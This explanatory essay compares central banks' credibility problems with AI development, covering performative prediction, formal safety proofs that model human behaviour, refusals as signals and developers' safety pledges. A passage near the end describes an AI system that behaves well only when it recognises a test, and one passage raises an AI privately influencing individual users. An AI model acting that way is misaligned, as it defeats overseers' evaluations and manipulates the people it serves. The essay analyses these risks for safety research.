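Central bankers have half a century of evidence on how people respond to a policy they know about, while AI developers have only a few years of it. The central bankers' evidence helps developers only where the two situations are alike. A search for this reference found no published point-by-point comparison of the two, so the comparisons below are this reference's own inferences except where a source is cited.

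Some papers have come close to making this comparison. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists economic policy among the areas where credible commitments matter, and considers AI systems that could make such commitments. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, puts an AI in the place of the households that respond to monetary policy. The closest link is the mathematical work of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) in *Performative Prediction*, on models whose use changes the data they predict. They noted that this problem was familiar in policymaking but neglected in machine learning.

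### When a model changes what it predicts

A machine learning developer normally assumes that new data will resemble the past data the model learned from. This assumption is wrong if people act on the model's predictions. If a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. In their framework, the data, *D*(θ), depends on the model's settings, θ, and the developer should judge the model by its average error on that data.

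Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model. Suppose outcomes average 10 + εθ when the system predicts θ, where ε measures how strongly people respond to the prediction. If the system predicts zero, outcomes average 10, so its developer retrains it to predict 10. Outcomes then average 10 + 10ε, and the developer retrains the system again.

| Prediction after | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −1.5 |
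|---|---|---|---|
| 1 retraining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 retrainings | 15 | 22 | −5 |
| 3 retrainings | 17.5 | 36.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 retrainings | 18.75 | 53.7 | −16.25 |
| Many retrainings | Settles at 20 | Grows without limit | Swings ever more widely |

When the system predicts 20 and ε is 0.5, outcomes average 20 and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, a fixed point of the kind economists use for rational expectations. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if people's response, ε, is smaller than γ/β. γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects those settings. For squared errors the ratio is 1, so retraining always leads to a stable model if outcomes move less than the prediction does.

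A stable model may not exist if people respond abruptly to its predictions. Suppose everyone avoids a road when an app predicts a traffic jam and takes it when the app predicts a clear run. Whatever the app predicts turns out wrong, and each retraining reverses the prediction.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose odds depend on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a group of borrowers default if the lender's model gives them a 50% risk, and that each 10 points of extra predicted risk adds 3 points to the default rate. The stable prediction is 64.3%, because that is also the share who then default. But a prediction of 75% has a lower average squared error (0.225 against 0.230), even though it overstates the risk. It raises the default rate to 67.5%, which makes the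 group's behaviour easier to predict. Training purely for accuracy can therefore favour a model that harms the people it describes.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can even be the worst one available. In a version of their example, a company chooses the quality of an AI service. Its revenue is quality times use, and its cost is half the square of quality. Customers' use is 0.75 times the quality they have come to know. At a quality of 2, use is 1.5 and profit is 3 − 2 = 1. But if the company takes use of 1.5 as given, its best choice is a quality of 1.5. Use then falls to 1.125, and the company lowers quality again. Quality, use and profit all fall toward zero, the stable point, although each cut looked sensible on the latest data.

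A developer who ignores how people will respond to a model makes the same mistake as the central bank in Barro and Gordon's model when it takes people's expectations of inflation as given. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers have to anticipate this response. In their method, the developer estimates how the data change with the model before choosing one, which is close to what Lucas asked of economists in 1976.

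Performative prediction leaves out credibility. It assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whereas Volcker's tight policy had different effects in 1980 and 1983 because people had changed their minds about the Fed. It also assumes that small changes in the model cause small changes in behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this assumption with models that derive behaviour from people's aims. Those models suit cases in which people look for loopholes, because a small change in a rule can then lead many people to use one.

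Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that a model is good. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are practically impossible to tell apart from them.

### A safety proof about people who know the policy

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees of AI safety, because tests can always miss a failure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't, provided the world model is right. They expect the world model will often have to include people.

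Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a good safety record in road tests may stop being a reliable guide. A proof has the same problem if its model of people comes from data collected before they knew the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specification allows one collision per 50 million miles. Drivers cut in front of the car once every 100 miles, and one cut-in in a million causes a collision. The car then has one collision per 100 million miles, and the proof succeeds. When drivers learn that the car always brakes for them, they cut in every 20 miles. The same car now has one collision per 20 million miles and no longer meets the specification.

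The developer might halve the risk of each cut-in by making the car brake earlier. If drivers notice this too and cut in every 8 miles, there is one collision per 16 million miles, more than before the improvement. In general, let *P* be the AI's policy, *R*₀ people's behaviour before they know the policy, and *R*(*P*) their behaviour afterwards. Old data can show that *P* is safe given *R*₀, but the developer needs a proof that *P* is safe given *R*(*P*). If the developer changes the policy to *P*′, people learn again, and the proof has to hold for *R*(*P*′). A proof about people is therefore reliable only at the fixed point, where the policy is safe given how people behave once they understand it.

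Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to avoid predicting this behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and very accurate, so they suggest that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier prove safety for each one. If the set includes what people will do after learning the policy, the proof holds at the fixed point without anyone having to find it. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland similarly advised central banks to use a rule that works tolerably well in several models.

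A larger set of behaviours makes the specification harder to meet. If the proof must cover drivers who cut in every mile, the collision risk of each cut-in has to fall from one in a million to one in 50 million. To achieve this, the car might have to drive too slowly to be useful.

It is also hard to know when the set is large enough. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, explains that a world model must be true but need not be exact. For example, it can simply set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. Physics can often justify such limits, but no comparable theory limits what people will try. A commenter asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

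The co-author concedes much of this. The method suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, and the co-author does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. The method is also less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out across many people. But people who read the same published policy may change their behaviour in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift.

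The proposal's best-known critics focus on the natural world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that scientists lack both complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology and accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one of the proposed biological proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, supports using world models but argues that they must cover people's social and mental lives as well as the physical world. Such a model would have to include people's beliefs about the AI, and those beliefs change when a developer publishes its policy.

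Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument, since outsiders can look for gaps in a list of the behaviours that a proof covers. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any day, the proof holds for a whole year with a probability of at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. For a model of people, however, the daily chance of error probably rises as more of them learn how the system works.

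Developers can also monitor a system in use and switch to a more cautious one if people do something the model did not allow for. This should work if people change their behaviour gradually, as drivers probably would. It protects less if they all act at once, as investors would have done by rushing to sell euros if the Swiss National Bank had hinted at ending its floor. Developers can find some gaps in the model in advance by publishing the policy and letting a limited group use the system long enough to learn how it behaves.

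### Parallels with the central bank record

Economists disagree about how much people learn about the economy from a surprise rate decision, but people can learn from an AI's surprise refusal in the same way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the mixture is dangerous. If the chatbot refuses 90% of questions about dangerous mixtures and 10% of questions about harmless ones, a refusal raises that probability to 50%. If the developer has announced that the chatbot refuses all questions about mixing cleaning products, the probability stays at 10% after a refusal, just as people learn nothing new about the economy from a rate decision they expected. Predictability matters most when the person asking wants to do harm, because an unexpected refusal may confirm that an idea would work.

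People also draw conclusions from what developers do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes stated commitments from "natural" signals, which organisations give through their ordinary work. It suggests judging trustworthiness partly by evidence other than promises, because outsiders find it hard to tell whether an AI developer's promises are credible.

The Fed put has a less obvious counterpart. A programmer who expects an AI to catch mistakes may check less. This isn't harmful in itself, just as Bornstein and Lorenzoni found that borrowing encouraged by a well-judged rescue need not be excessive. The danger is greater if many businesses depend on one AI model. Suppose a developer has promised to withdraw the model if it proves unsafe, and that withdrawal would cost each business without a backup $100,000 a day. Keeping the promise would cost ten such businesses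 a total of $1 million a day, and 10,000 of them $1 billion. Each business has less reason to pay for a backup if it sees that most others have none, because the developer is then unlikely to withdraw the model. The banks in Farhi and Tirole's paper make a rescue likely in the same way.

Promises tied to a number are common in AI, but they work differently from the Swiss floor. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes pledges to take specific precautions if a model reaches a specific capability. By then, three leading developers had published such frameworks and sixteen companies had said they would. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released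 a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

A score of 49% could mean that the limit made xAI's models more honest, or that xAI tuned them to the test. xAI ran the test and could reinterpret its scope, whereas the Swiss National Bank could not reinterpret the market price of a euro. No investor could profit from the broken promise, so nothing forced xAI to abandon it openly. AI pledges can therefore weaken gradually, and option prices do not show how much people doubt them.

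The advice now given to central banks may suit developers better than fixed numbers. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, recommends that a bank explain its policy framework and reaction function rather than promise a single path for interest rates. Hofmann, Rees and Rottner (2026) warn that revising guidance can damage a bank's reputation and credibility. But Schembri and Globerman point out that a more flexible commitment has less effect. A developer that promises only to use its judgment will rarely break its word, but outsiders will learn very little from that promise about what the developer will do.

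Central banks have often misjudged how people respond, as the forward guidance puzzle showed. AI developers can measure responses much better, because a company can give two versions of a model to two randomly chosen groups of users, whereas the Fed has only one policy rate. But a small trial does not show how people will behave once everyone knows the policy and can learn from one another, just as adding citations to one web page did not show what would happen when every page had them.

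The reputation models apply most strongly to an AI that behaves well in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it is hard to rule out, by testing, a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The weak central bank in Backus and Driffill's model hides in a similar way. If, as in the earlier example, a system has a 20% chance of being safe and an unsafe one passes each test half the time, ten passes raise the probability that it is safe to 99.6%. But if an unsafe system can recognise every test, it always passes, and the probability stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

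Volcker convinced people that he was tough on inflation by accepting a deep recession to bring it down. A developer can give similar evidence by delaying a profitable model, and the more money it loses by doing so, the stronger the evidence. An AI system itself loses nothing when it refuses a request, so it is unclear what the equivalent would be.

### How an AI differs from a central bank

A central bank's committee can decide to do what its statement says. An AI model's behaviour comes from training and may not match the document its developer has written, so people have more reason to watch what it does than to rely on the text. However, a finished model stays the same after people have acted on its promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out actions under conditions set in advance. The government in Kydland and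 Prescott's model had no such device. The paper also warns that binding commitments can prevent people from correcting mistakes and make extortion easier. An AI model's commitment lasts only until the developer replaces the model.

An AI model is easier to study than a central bank because it runs as many copies. The Fed's committee currently decides on its rate eight times a year. If a model handles a million requests a day and fails at one in 10,000, it fails about 100 times a day, and researchers with access to the answers could quickly learn how it behaves. But all the copies share the same flaws and act in seconds, so a mistake can spread before anyone responds, whereas a late rate rise takes several quarters to do harm.

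Developers also replace their models often, and one version's good record is weaker evidence about the next, as with the hidden changes of leadership in Phelan's model. Frequent retraining can stop people's behaviour from settling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys methods that slow retraining to avoid large jumps. In the earlier example with ε = −1.5, where people move against the prediction, a developer who moves only halfway towards the new data gets successive predictions of 5, 3.75 and 4.06, which settle towards 4. Half-steps do not help when ε is 1.2, because people then amplify every change. Gradual moves did little for the Fed in Stein and Sunderam's model because investors saw through them, but gradual retraining can work even if everyone understands it.

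Central banks speak to everyone at once, while an AI can explain itself to each person separately. This should reduce misunderstandings, since an AI could ask what a person had understood and correct any mistakes. But nobody can easily check whether it has told everyone the same thing, and people can't rely on others having heard the same promise. It might also learn how to influence each person. In the loan example, the most accurate model made borrowers easier to predict by pushing them into default, and a system that can speak to people privately would have many more ways to do something similar.

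People may increasingly use AIs to monitor an AI. Shi simulated an economy in which an AI agent, trained by trial and error, decides how much to consume, store and hold in cash. When the simulated central bank raised money growth from 0% to 1% per period, the agent adjusted in the direction that rational expectations predict, but not by the full amount. Inflation settled at 1%, matching money growth, when the agent experimented a lot, and at about 1.5% when it experimented little. The simulation was small and had a single representative household, so it is weak evidence about AI systems that read policy documents. If such systems learn quickly, behaviour should reach the fixed point sooner, which makes economists' methods more useful. But the systems may also find loopholes sooner, and copies of one model could all make the same error.

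The largest difference is who gives each institution its authority. Legislation sets the Fed's goals, and its chair testifies to Congress. *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile* (2023) summarises the usual argument for central bank independence, which is that an independent bank can commit more credibly to stable prices because it has less reason to surprise people for a short-term gain. AI developers are companies that choose their own aims, can rewrite them, and have competitors. No government can appoint an unusually cautious developer the way Rogoff proposed appointing a conservative central banker, although regulation can have some of the same effect. Customers can switch to another AI more easily than they can stop using their country's currency. This gives a developer a reason to keep the promises its customers care about, but it does much less to protect people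 who are not its customers.
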